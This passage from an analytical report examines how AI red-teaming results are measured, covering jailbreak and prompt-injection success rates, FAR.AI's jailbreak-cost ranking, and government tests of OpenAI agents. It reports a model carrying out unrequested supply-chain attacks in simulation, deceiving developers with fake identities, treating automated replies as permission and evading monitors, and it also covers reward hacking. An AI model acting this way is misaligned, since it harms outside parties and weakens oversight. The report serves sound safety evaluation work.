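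The two rates are indeed calculated differently, the single-turn rate as a share of prompts and the multi-turn rate as a share of attacks. Conversations contained about 4.8 attacks on average, so if one attack succeeded in each, the multi-turn rate would be about 21 per cent even though the attacker had succeeded in every conversation. Nova 2 Lite's 7.89 per cent could therefore mean success in anywhere from roughly 8 to 38 per cent of conversations, depending on how concentrated the successes were.

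Cisco calculated its margins of error as if every attack were an independent trial. With about 466 attacks on each model, that gives GPT-5.4 a margin of about 4 percentage points either way. But these attacks came from only about 97 conversations. If all the attacks in a conversation tended to succeed or fail together, the margin would be closer to 9 points. GPT-5.4 would still have done much worse in conversation than on single prompts, but the differences among the five Claude models, which scored between 11 and 16 per cent, might be due to chance.

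Conley and Chang acknowledge several other limits. Their colleagues deliberately included prompts with high success rates, so the results describe this collection of prompts, not how often models fail in everyday use. They took the verdicts on success from existing data and did not recheck them. They also warn readers not to rely on results for particular subjects, since most models faced only five attacks on each. A model that resisted all five could still have a true failure rate of up to 45 per cent.

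Cisco's most convincing comparison is between the two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast, which it tested in the same way. Switching on reasoning, which lets a model work through a problem before it replies, cut the multi-turn attack success rate by about half. One version's replies might be harder to judge, but that seems unlikely to explain a difference of 45 percentage points. A report on "Grok 4.1 Fast" that didn't state whether reasoning was on would be nearly useless.

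All these rates are for models without the filters that a finished product normally has. Chang said in Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* that such protections reduce the risk but do not eliminate it. A buyer would need to test the product to learn how much they reduce it.

### Gray Swan's tracker

On 1 December 2026, Gray Swan (2026) launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public comparison of AI models on 17 benchmarks. One benchmark covers indirect prompt injection, the kind of attack in the email example. iAfrica, citing TechCrunch, reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon was compromised 2.3 per cent of the time "within 15 attacks", and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3 per cent of the time.

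Both figures count scenarios in which at least one of 15 attacks succeeded, so they give only a range for the average success rate of a single attack. For Nemotron, with 94.3 per cent of scenarios compromised, that rate could be anywhere from about 6 per cent, if exactly one attack worked in each compromised scenario, to 94.3 per cent, if all 15 did. For Gemini 4 Argon, the range is from about 0.15 to 2.3 per cent. Nemotron was far more vulnerable in this test, but these two figures aren't enough to calculate how many times more likely a single malicious email is to succeed against it.

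UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* specifies that these were 15 different attacks, which is a harder test than 15 repeats of one because a model that reliably resists one attack may still be vulnerable to another. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports the same figures as "attack success rates" without giving the number of attacks. A reader could easily compare them with Claude Opus 4.5's 4.7 per cent for one attempt and draw a false conclusion.

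The tracker also measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without completing its task. iAfrica gives a rate of 0.8 per cent "across 25 scenarios" for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. One failed scenario in 25 would already be 4 per cent, so the rate must be based on something smaller, such as repeated runs of each scenario. Its reliability depends on the number of runs and how much their results varied. This rate shouldn't be mixed with the others, because reward hacking doesn't require an attacker.

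Definitions of success vary even within Gray Swan's work. In a competition that the company described in March 2026, 464 people attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios. Gray Swan counted an attack as successful only if the model carried out the harmful action and also hid it from the user. Participants made more than 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 (about 3 per cent) succeeded. Without the concealment requirement, the success rate for the same attempts would have been the same or higher. In their paper on the competition, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a threat in which an agent reads hostile instructions in emails, documents or code. The requirement suits this threat because a user who sees nothing wrong has no reason to intervene. But an irreversible action, such as sending a confidential file to a stranger, does harm whether or not the user notices.

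The 3 per cent rate also depends on the participants. They could learn from their failures and from one another, so their attempts were not independent. A beginner who failed many times would lower the rate, even though the models would be no safer.

Gray Swan sells testing and protection to AI developers, some of which appear in its rankings. It says it funds the public tests itself, keeps editorial control and publishes a policy on conflicts of interest. Nvidia helped develop 12 of the 17 benchmarks and still had the most vulnerable model in the prompt injection results, which is some evidence against favouritism. Gray Swan also publishes the underlying results, so others can check its conclusions.

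### What a report must state

A reader can interpret an attack success rate only if the report states:

- the exact version of the system, its settings and which filters were on
- the attacker's assumed aims, access and knowledge
- how the testers chose the requests, and why complying with them would be harmful
- what counts as a success, with examples of borderline cases
- whether the rate is a share of requests, attacks, conversations or scenarios
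- how many attempts each goal allowed, and whether these were repeats, different attacks or adaptations to earlier replies
- whether the testers developed or selected the attack on the same requests they used to score it
- who or what judged the replies, and how often it was wrong about each system and each type of attack
- the number of trials, how far they were independent, and the margin of error.

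Some researchers try many jailbreaks on a set of requests and select the one with the highest success rate to report. Part of its success may be luck with those particular requests, so they should test it on new requests before anyone relies on the figure.

Goel and colleagues add a list of records for auditors, including the judge's configuration and a log of every prompt and reply, with digital fingerprints that would reveal later changes. Such a log can also help researchers correct misleading comparisons. Chouldechova and colleagues found that these are often impossible to correct unless the original researchers kept very detailed data, and that published definitions of success rates were often ambiguous.

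Developers' own reports still fall far short of this standard. VentureBeat compared what four leading companies disclosed about prompt injection in spring 2026 and found that no two disclosures matched. Anthropic reported that attackers had hijacked its newest model in a web browser 31.5 per cent of the time before safeguards took effect, and the other three published nothing comparable. Careless readers could mistake Anthropic's fuller disclosure for evidence that its model was the weakest.

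### What a sound rate leaves out

Suppose a firm measures its email assistant properly and finds that hidden instructions succeed in 5 per cent of scenarios within 15 attacks. The executive who approves the product can compare this rate with the risk the firm will accept, but an engineer cannot tell from it whether to retrain the model, improve the filter or change the approval rule.

Success rates for each type of attack can help developers decide where they might start. In Cisco's single-turn tests, for example, Imposter AI prompts succeeded 37.5 per cent of the time, more than any other type. A team can also switch off one control at a time and repeat the test. If the success rate barely changes without a filter, that filter probably did little to stop those attacks.

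Somebody still has to examine the successful attacks to find out why they worked. In the email example, the approval rule did not apply to forwarded messages. Further training might make the model less likely to obey hidden instructions, cutting the attack success rate from 5 per cent to 1, but any attack that got past the model could still forward a confidential contract outside the firm without approval.

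## Government tests of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-6 Astra

Testers can usually explain a failure better if the developer lets them see how the system works. OpenAI has given such access to CAISI, NIST's AI testing centre, and to the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). In 2025, both tried to bypass the protections of ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that uses a computer and browses the web for its user. In 2026, AISI tested a much more capable model, GPT-6 Astra, with some of its protections turned off, to see what it would attempt.

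### Two software flaws and a hijacked agent

CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which helped its team understand the architecture. The team, which included specialists in cybersecurity and AI agent security, later attacked the version OpenAI released in July 2025. The main public account of the results is OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

The team found two new traditional software vulnerabilities. At first it thought attackers could not use them because the product's other security measures would block them. It then combined them with agent hijacking, a form of indirect prompt injection. The combined attack bypassed several AI-based protections and worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, a skilled attacker could have taken remote control of the computer systems that the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on other websites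 where they had logged in. CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day.

This is a good argument for novelty. An engineer who assessed either software flaw alone could reasonably have given it low priority, as CAISI's experts might have done at first. Nobody could have known how serious the flaws were until somebody invented the attack that combined them with a weakness in the agent.

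OpenAI doesn't state how many attempts the 50 per cent figure is based on. This hardly matters for the decision to repair the product, since an attack this harmful would need an urgent fix even at 20 per cent. The number of attempts matters much more after the fix, when somebody has to show that the rate has fallen to nearly zero.

OpenAI also doesn't describe what it changed or explain how the two flaws got into a released product. The speed of the repair suggests a software patch or a new setting, because retraining a model and checking the result would normally take longer. If so, the repair broke this chain, but hostile instructions may still have been able to hijack the agent, and another software flaw could have given attackers a similar route.

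### Repeated attacks on the biological safeguards

AISI's work for OpenAI began in May 2025 and continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. Its testers looked for universal jailbreaks that would defeat the safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave them far more than any customer gets:

- unreleased prototypes of the safeguards
- "helpful-only" versions of its models, without some of the usual restrictions
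- its internal policy guidance on biological misuse
- the chain of thought, or written-out reasoning, of the models that monitor conversations for misuse
- tests with selected protections off, so that they could examine the others separately.

OpenAI also disabled the system that bans accounts, so the testers could carry on after setting off alarms.

AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked again. The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI built special configurations to follow up on AISI's findings. Microsoft used the same break-fix cycle on its Phi-3 models, but here an outside team did much of the attacking.

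AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports to OpenAI. Some described configurations in which harmful material could enter or leave the product without triggering moderation, and OpenAI changed the product's configuration in response. In response to others, it corrected how it enforced its policies or further trained its classifiers, the programs that detect forbidden content. OpenAI also used AISI's universal jailbreaks to measure and improve its monitors.

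The testers' access probably helped them tell these causes apart. When a dangerous answer gets through, the monitor may have misclassified it or never received it. An outsider sees the same answer in both cases, but a tester who can read the monitor's reasoning can see whether it processed the answer. Training the monitor might solve the first problem, but the second requires a change in the surrounding software.

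OpenAI is unusually specific about the remaining risk. Towards the end of testing, AISI could still find universal attacks on the full system, but developing them took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. OpenAI concludes that its monitoring would probably flag anyone trying to develop such an attack, and that they would eventually lose their account.

That conclusion depends on the ban system, which was off during AISI's tests. The flags show that there were grounds for a ban, but not that the system would have imposed one in time. An attacker might spread the work over several accounts, or develop the attack on another company's model and use only the finished version on OpenAI's. The flags raised during development also don't show how many a finished jailbreak triggers when somebody copies it.

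Later evidence suggests that safeguards in general were improving but still beatable. In December 2025, the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* summarised two years of AISI's tests. The time AISI needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours, but its testers could still bypass the safeguards of every system they had tried. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, which may reduce the human effort required.

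### What outsiders can check

The two institutes published short accounts of their own. AISI confirms in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that OpenAI and Anthropic gave it non-public tools and details of their safeguards. CAISI confirms that it identified security issues with both companies and that its research led to improvements. Both institutes refer readers to the companies' blog posts for details, which leaves much of the account dependent on OpenAI's own statements.

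| Claim about the 2025 tests | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| CAISI found security problems in OpenAI's systems | OpenAI and CAISI |
| The combined attack worked about half the time | OpenAI |
| OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day | OpenAI; CAISI refers to improvements in general |
| AISI had access to non-public tools and safeguard details | OpenAI and AISI |
| The safeguards became substantially stronger | OpenAI, which attributes this view to AISI |

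Only the developer and the testers know which protections failed, what AISI's reports contained and how many problems OpenAI fully solved. Some of this should stay private, because a working jailbreak for biological questions could help someone do serious harm. But OpenAI could have published how many fixes AISI retested, because that number would not help an attacker.

AISI attacked successive versions of the safeguards, so it must have seen whether at least some of the fixes held. That is more retesting than many conventional assessments include. OpenAI doesn't mention anyone repeating CAISI's attack after the repair. No organisation outside the collaboration appears to have confirmed any of the fixes.

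CAISI's test was much more novel than CISA's assessment, but CISA's report is far more useful to an outside engineer. CAISI presumably told OpenAI's engineers in private which controls had failed and why. The public learned the category of flaw, but learned where fixes belonged only for the biological safeguards.

### GPT-6 Astra's unrequested attacks

In the 2025 tests, people attacked AI systems. AISI's 2026 test examined whether Astra would attack targets nobody had asked it to attack. Agents in several earlier cyber tests, including one of AISI's, had attacked real organisations without being asked to.

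AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports on attacks that reach victims through software they install or depend on. AISI told Astra only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation. AISI ran the test in Petri, a tool in which language models simulate the entire scenario, so Astra's actions did not affect real systems. To measure what the model would attempt "with no interventions", AISI left out OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which are meant to block unsanctioned attacks.

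Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra created fake identities to deceive software developers, posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews, and delivered malicious code to open-source projects.

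AISI also tested whether unclear instructions explained Astra's attacks on simulated internet targets. It rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed such attacks, so unclear wording cannot be the whole explanation.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked for permission. An approval step that answers automatically provides little control, and anyone who runs agents could fix it with ordinary software that blocks risky actions until a person responds. A separate test is needed to find out whether Astra would obey a refusal.

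AISI based its test on what models had done in earlier incidents, so the type of attack was not new. AISI considers information about past incidents valuable for assessing new models. It also warns that a full assessment has to detect failures that no earlier model has shown, and that nobody yet has a reliable way to do this. That is a good reason for some testers to look for new failures, but the 29.2 per cent figure is useful because AISI gave two older models the same test.

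### Tendency, capability and residual risk

The 29.2 per cent is not the chance that a customer's copy of Astra will attack somebody. To estimate that, we would have to multiply three probabilities:

P(harm) = P(S) × P(A | S) × P(M | A, S)

Here S means that a task puts the model in a situation like AISI's, A means that the model carries out an attack if nothing intervenes, and M means that the controls fail to stop it. AISI's result is an estimate of the second probability from a simulation.

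Suppose, for illustration, that one task in a thousand creates such a situation and the controls miss one attack in a hundred. About 3 tasks in a million would then lead to a successful attack. If the controls missed one attack in five, the figure would be about 58 in a million. The residual risk is about twenty times greater in the second case, even though the model's tendency is the same.

AISI notes that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour. Measuring how often they succeed would require a test with the safeguards on. AISI adds that isolating and monitoring the model may also be necessary, and that both may become less reliable as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee. A miss rate measured on Sol may therefore not apply to Astra.

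A test with every control on would be closer to what the public needs to know, but it could hide a serious change in the model. Two products could each cause harm once in a million tasks, one because its model almost never attempts an attack and the other because a classifier catches nearly all of its model's regular attempts. The second product would be far more dangerous if someone misconfigured the classifier or found a way around it. By AISI's figures, controls would have to stop about 78 per cent of Astra's attacks just to bring its rate down to that of Sol with no controls.

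Some people also use models with the controls off. According to OpenAI, AISI had disabled Sol's cyber classifiers and given the agents live internet access in the earlier test that went wrong. The classifiers therefore didn't protect outsiders the agents could reach, and much of the actual risk depended on how the model tended to behave.

The same distinction applies to tests of misuse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives jailbreak results for the model without its production safeguards, which OpenAI says measure only one layer of protection. In its plans for Astra, OpenAI treats malicious users and the model's own unauthorised actions as separate routes to harm. A classifier might work well against one and badly against the other, so each needs a separate test result with the safeguards on.

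Controls-off tests can also measure capability, meaning what a model can do when told to attack. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that both Astra models took over the target systems in every completed run, while Sol always failed. The median run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. These results don't show whether either model would attack without being asked, because both were told to attack.

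The network in that test had automated protection on its machines but no security staff or AI to respond to an intrusion, and AISI had turned off some Windows protections for technical reasons. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the UK National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up, but warned against taking it as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

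OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released model has stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. This is a fair point about the product's risk, but it doesn't change what the tested model could do. Measuring how much the stricter safeguards help would require running the same test on the released version.

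### Opposite rankings of Astra and Sol

AISI found that Astra completed unrequested attacks about 4.6 times as often as Sol, but in OpenAI's own tests Astra was better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. One of OpenAI's simulations used more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's work with Codex, its coding agent. Monitors flagged 34 cases of more serious misbehaviour by Astra and 73 by Sol, according to the security company Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. That is about 6 and 13 flags per 10,000 tasks.

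Both rankings may be correct, since OpenAI's simulation drew on everyday programming, while AISI recreated a situation in which earlier models had gone wrong. A model could be more restrained than its predecessor in ordinary work and still attack more often during a cyber evaluation.

The measures also differ. A flag records only behaviour that a monitor noticed, and OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when told to. That doesn't show that Astra evaded them in the Codex simulation, but it is a reason not to treat the number of flags as the number of offences. AISI's figure counts completed attacks, so it partly reflects skill, and a weaker model might try just as often and fail. Skill probably doesn't fully explain the figure, because AISI also saw a higher rate of unsanctioned activity from Astra more generally.

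AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of its results. A model that notices signs of a simulation may behave better because it expects someone to grade it, or worse because it concludes that nobody can get hurt. Anthropic had a similar difficulty when it recreated one of its own incidents. Two newer Claude models took harmful actions less often than the original model, and did so only after stating that their environment was simulated. That result is somewhat reassuring if the models can reliably recognise a simulation, but a model could mistake a real network for one. AISI concluded from its transcripts and the earlier incidents that Astra might attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

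### Access and independence

Astra's suspicion that the reply was automated appeared in its reasoning, so AISI could report it. A tester who saw only the model's actions might have concluded that Astra believed it had permission. A clearer message would correct that belief, but a model that goes ahead despite its doubts also needs different training.

Testers' access varies by developer and model. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research. The testers could read the full chain of thought of the three Anthropic models but not that of GPT-5. If testers find more troubling reasoning in one company's models, the reason may be that they could read more of those models' reasoning. A report should therefore state the testers' access to each model separately.

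Deep access can also make a test less like a real attack. OpenAI points out that AISI found some failures that outsiders would have had much more trouble finding. These failures are still worth fixing, since attackers may have more time than testers and information can leak. But the success rate of well-informed testers is not an estimate of the rate for ordinary criminals.

The harm to independence is harder to measure. These arrangements are voluntary, so a tester that hopes to examine the next model has a reason to stay on good terms with its developer. The public accounts contain no evidence that OpenAI used this to influence a result. Developers may also help set the conditions of a test. Before Astra's release, OpenAI said it would give outside testers recommended security controls for risky work. This was sensible after that summer's incidents, but it could also affect what the testers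 could examine.

The testers also advise the developers they test. When CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute, it planned to give OpenAI and Anthropic feedback on how to make their models safer. AISI aims both to inform governments about risks and to help developers strengthen their systems. A team that has spent months improving a safeguard is partly judging its own work when it declares the safeguard stronger. In 2025, the public learned AISI's verdict from OpenAI's blog.

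AISI's report on Astra is good evidence that a tester can cooperate closely with a developer and still criticise it. AISI published an unflattering result under its own name, and it conflicted with OpenAI's claim that Astra was better than Sol at staying in scope. But the report came out 25 days after OpenAI released the model, too late to inform the first customers.

Governments could keep most of the benefits of access by dividing the work between two teams. One would see the internal details and help with repairs. The other would take no part in the repairs, attack the finished product with all its controls on, and publish the results itself. For CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent, the second team would have needed to publish only how many times it repeated the attack after the fix and how many of those attempts succeeded.

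## FAR.AI's ranking of models by the cost of a jailbreak

Testers who can't see inside a system can still measure how much effort it takes to break it. In 2025 Anthropic reported that effort as the hours people spent attacking one of its safeguards. In July 2026 the non-profit FAR.AI converted effort into dollars and ranked models from four companies by the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. The dollar figure depends heavily on the attacker the testers have in mind, which limits its use as the measure of residual risk that most red-team reports lack.

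### Anthropic's hours and bounties

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are safeguard programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic wrote a "constitution" of rules about permitted and forbidden content and used it to generate training examples in various languages and styles (The Decoder, 2025).

According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a prototype withstood thousands of hours of attacks by people looking for a universal jailbreak. An unofficial summary, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers*, puts the top reward at $15,000 and reports that no participant succeeded. But the prototype also refused many harmless requests and needed a lot of extra computing power.

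Anthropic then built a lighter version and tested it on 10,000 artificially generated jailbreak prompts. The classifiers reduced the share that succeeded from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. The new version refused an additional 0.38 per cent of harmless requests and used 23.7 per cent more computing power. The thousands of hours of red-teaming had tested the earlier version, which was hardly practical, so the evidence for the practical version came from artificial prompts.

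A public round followed from 3 to 10 February 2025. Participants had to use a single jailbreak to pass eight levels of questions about chemical weapons, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks*. The newsletter item *Anthropic develops robust defense against universal jailbreaks* reports rewards of up to $20,000. According to the unofficial summary, 339 people took part in more than 300,000 interactions. The system held for five days before four participants passed all eight levels. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a true universal jailbreak.

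Total hours are hard to interpret because 3,000 hours could come from a thousand beginners who each try for three hours or from one expert, who is far more likely to succeed. The 40-fold increase that AISI reported is easier to interpret because it was in the time AISI's own experts took to break a system. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on universal jailbreaks, Davies reported only a weak relationship between a model's capability and its resistance to them. Capability statistically accounted for about a tenth of the variation in resistance, so developers can't expect safeguards to improve just because their models do.

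Anthropic began using the classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and its researchers described a more efficient successor in 2026. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, the technical report on FAR.AI's ranking, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) consider the latest safeguards of Anthropic and OpenAI much stronger than their predecessors, though still imperfect. They attribute the improvement to more than a year of work on layered defences.

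### How FAR.AI assembled 1,500 attacks

FAR.AI collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums, and added a few of its own. It rewrote most of the public ones because developers tend to block the exact wording of widely circulated prompts.

Twenty-three of the techniques are core strategies that carry the harmful request, for example inside a story or an unfinished document. Another 21 add pressure or context, such as a claim to professional authority. The other 23 either change the form of the text or send a fixed follow-up message after the model replies. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, FAR.AI's chief executive Adam Gleave compares many of the best techniques to social engineering. Almost none of them works alone.

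The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so FAR.AI tested a sample. A program assembled 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer assembled another 500 from techniques that had worked before. Both sets covered the core strategies roughly evenly.

FAR.AI tested each model with up to 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half of the requests stated a malicious purpose, and the other half asked for technical information with little legitimate use. Outside experts reviewed the second half for realism and harm. They agreed less about chemistry and explosives, where dangerous knowledge overlaps with ordinary industrial knowledge.

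To save money, FAR.AI tested the attacks in stages. A combination first had to work on at least four of eight requests in a domain, then on at least half of 24 new ones. FAR.AI tested the combinations that passed both stages on all 72 requests, and called a combination a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 54 of them (three quarters).

As a baseline, FAR.AI also sent every request ten times without a jailbreak. Grok 4.5 complied at least once with 15 of the 360 requests, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro with one each, and Claude Fable 5 with none. Repetition alone therefore doesn't explain the results, which answers the objection that Chouldechova and colleagues raised about other studies.

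### The judge's missed jailbreaks

Modern models often reply politely to a dangerous request without providing anything dangerous, so a judge that looks for an agreeable opening will count too many successes. FAR.AI used a small OpenAI model to score each reply on whether it complied, whether it was relevant to the attacker's goal, and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. A reply had to pass all three tests to count as a success.

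FAR.AI's red team checked this judge against 600 replies the team had labelled by hand. The judge wrongly flagged 2.3 per cent of the harmless replies and missed 23.6 per cent of the real jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they may have undercounted universal jailbreaks, but argue that this doesn't affect the comparison between models.

That is probably right for Grok and Gemini, since the judge missed a similar share of jailbreaks on both (it was tested on the older Grok 4.3). There is no such evidence for the two stronger companies. The check included 200 replies from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but a second review found no real jailbreaks among them, so we can't calculate how often the judge would miss one.

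The judge's misses matter most in biology, where random search found no universal jailbreak on any of the four models. The judge missed a third of the real jailbreaks there. At that rate, a combination that worked on all 72 requests would score 48 on average, below the 54 it needed, so the result of zero is less certain than it looks. The models' strength in biology is probably still real, because the developers' filters blocked most plain biological requests, and the same testing had found ten universal jailbreaks in biology on Grok 4.3.

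FAR.AI did not check whether the harmful replies were accurate. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that one study found accuracy fell by up to 92 per cent after a jailbreak, while recent work by Anthropic found almost no drop in newer models. A developer would be unwise to rely on jailbreaks making a model less accurate.

### From jailbreaks to dollars

FAR.AI calculated each headline price as an average, dividing what it had spent on random search by the number of universal jailbreaks found. This gave about $58 per jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which implies total spending of roughly $3,700 and $5,000.

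An attacker needs only one jailbreak, however, and has to find out which one is reliable. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate the cost for somebody who works through the combinations one at a time. This attacker tries each combination on eight requests, drops it if fewer than half succeed, and otherwise continues to 103. At that size, a test has an 80 per cent chance of recognising a jailbreak that works 85 per cent of the time, and at most a 5 per cent chance of passing one that works only 75 per cent of the time. The estimate is roughly:

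cost = price per request × requests per combination × combinations tried × redundancy

Suppose a request costs 5 cents, one combination in ten passes the first eight requests, and one in fifty is universal. The attacker sends an average of 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 requests per combination and tries about 50 combinations, so the search costs about $44. If the attacker sent all 103 requests for every combination, it would cost about $258.

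The redundancy factor corrects for near-duplicate jailbreaks. If two combinations contain four techniques each and share three, they have five different techniques between them and an overlap of 3/5, or 0.6. Ten equally good jailbreaks that all overlap this much count as about 1.6 independent ones, so the estimated cost is 6.4 times what it would be for ten independent ones. The reasoning is that an attacker who searches at random will take longer to find a single cluster of similar jailbreaks than to find any one of ten scattered ones.

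This correction is also a good reason to give little weight to the total counts. The press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports 448 "distinct" universal jailbreaks for Grok and 249 for Gemini, but these are different mixtures of the same 67 techniques.

| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random combinations | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
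| Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert combinations | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Average cost, random search | $58 | $278 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Estimated cost by domain, with the short first test | $102–206 | $307–581 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Estimated cost by domain, without it | $719–954 | $1,900–6,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

The domain costs for Grok and Gemini leave out biology, where the estimate is also over $14,200.

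Every method ranks the models in the same order, which is the study's strongest result. The size of the gap is much less certain. FAR.AI's "hundredfold" comes from comparing a simple average for Grok with a lower bound from the more elaborate calculation. For Gemini, the same comparison gives a factor of about 50. Without the short first test, a jailbreak in Gemini's most expensive domain costs $6,200, so the demonstrated gap there is little more than twofold, though the true gap may be larger.

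The methods also differ on where a model is weakest. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, puts the cost of a cyber jailbreak on Grok at $24 and describes cyber as that model's weakest domain. The more elaborate estimate for cyber is $206, the highest of the four domains in which random search broke Grok. An engineer deciding which of those domains to fix first would start with cyber based on the first estimate but leave it until last based on the second.

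The announcement also claims that $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every domain, but the technical report doesn't support this. A jailbreak counted towards the $58 figure if it was universal in at least one domain. Most of the jailbreaks from random search worked in only one domain, and none worked in biology.

### Why finding nothing gives a price

When a search finds no jailbreak, the cost of one can't be calculated directly, because that would mean dividing by zero. FAR.AI instead uses the upper bound on the success rate. After 1,000 failures, the share of combinations that work could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, someone searching at random would need to try 333 combinations on average to find one that works. The reported $14,200 is equivalent to about $43 per combination tried.

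FAR.AI interprets this figure as the least an attacker would have to spend if a universal jailbreak exists, but it is a lower bound on the average cost, and a lucky attacker could spend less. For example, if 3 combinations in 1,000 worked, an attacker would have about a 26 per cent chance of finding one in the first hundred, for around $4,300.

The figure is also doubtful. It is the same whether or not the attacker uses the short first test, and the same for all four models in biology. Under Timm and colleagues' formula, it should vary with the model's price and the number of requests, so they seem to have applied one common ceiling. If that ceiling assumes the full test of 103 requests for every combination, the bound for an attacker who usually stops after eight could be more than ten times lower. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would still be ahead, but by less than the press release suggests.

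### A minimum standard made of known attacks

FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards with the ranking. A model meets the standard if none of the listed techniques, alone or in a combination that testers can readily find, reliably makes it give practical help with these weapons or with cyberattacks. A model that fails is vulnerable to public attacks that other developers already know how to stop. FAR.AI does not promise that meeting the standard makes a model secure.

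This is a strong reason to test with known attacks rather than novel ones. A developer that receives a new exploit may reasonably reply that nobody has a defence yet, and may need months of research to find one. It can't give that reply when two competitors sell products that withstand the attack. It can ask its engineers to build a similar defence and can estimate the cost.

A shared standard could also settle arguments about severity. Gleave says one developer dismissed a jailbreak as "not on our roadmap" although FAR.AI considered it serious, while another developer treated the same kind of output as an emergency. FAR.AI suggests that governments could make the standard a condition of public contracts.

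Developers could train their models against this list, as they could against any other. The huge number of combinations makes that harder, and FAR.AI says it held some attacks back and will revise the standard. Retests with techniques from outside the list would show whether a model's defences extend beyond the 67 listed techniques.

### Which part of the system needs repair

Timm and colleagues recommend several places for fixes:

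- a monitor that reads the model's reasoning before the user sees a reply
- classifiers that look for signs of harmful output in the model's internal activity
- separate filters on inputs and outputs, which can decode disguised text and take the whole conversation into account
- training that stops a user's instructions from overriding those of the developer
- tests of attacks in combination, with successful ones kept for later use.

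Gleave would start with the monitor, because he finds that even a jailbroken model tends to write openly in its reasoning about the harm it is about to do. His second choice is to train the model to reason about whether to refuse, which also gives the monitor more to read. He is more cautious about classifiers that use the model's internal activity. They take little compute, but several defences that depend on the same internal signals may fail together.

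This is sensible advice for any developer, but it isn't a diagnosis of Grok or Gemini. FAR.AI tested the models through the same kind of interface that customers use, so it usually could not see which layer had failed. The best clue is in an appendix, which records how often each company's system blocked a request before the model began to answer. These are the rates for the technical requests, sent without a jailbreak:

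| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 80.6% | 97.2% | 100% | 80.6% |
| Chemical | 38.9% | 2.8% | 100% | 2.8% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 2.8% | 0% | 100% | 19.9% |
| Explosives | 0% | 0% | 100% | 5.6% |
| Cyber | 0% | 0% | 100% | 80.6% |

Grok and Gemini have strong filters in biology, the one domain where random search failed against them, and hardly any in three other domains. This suggests that SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind could extend a filter they already have. It also fits Gleave's explanation that developers started with biology, partly because their voluntary commitments focused on it, and that safeguards take about a year to become ready for use.

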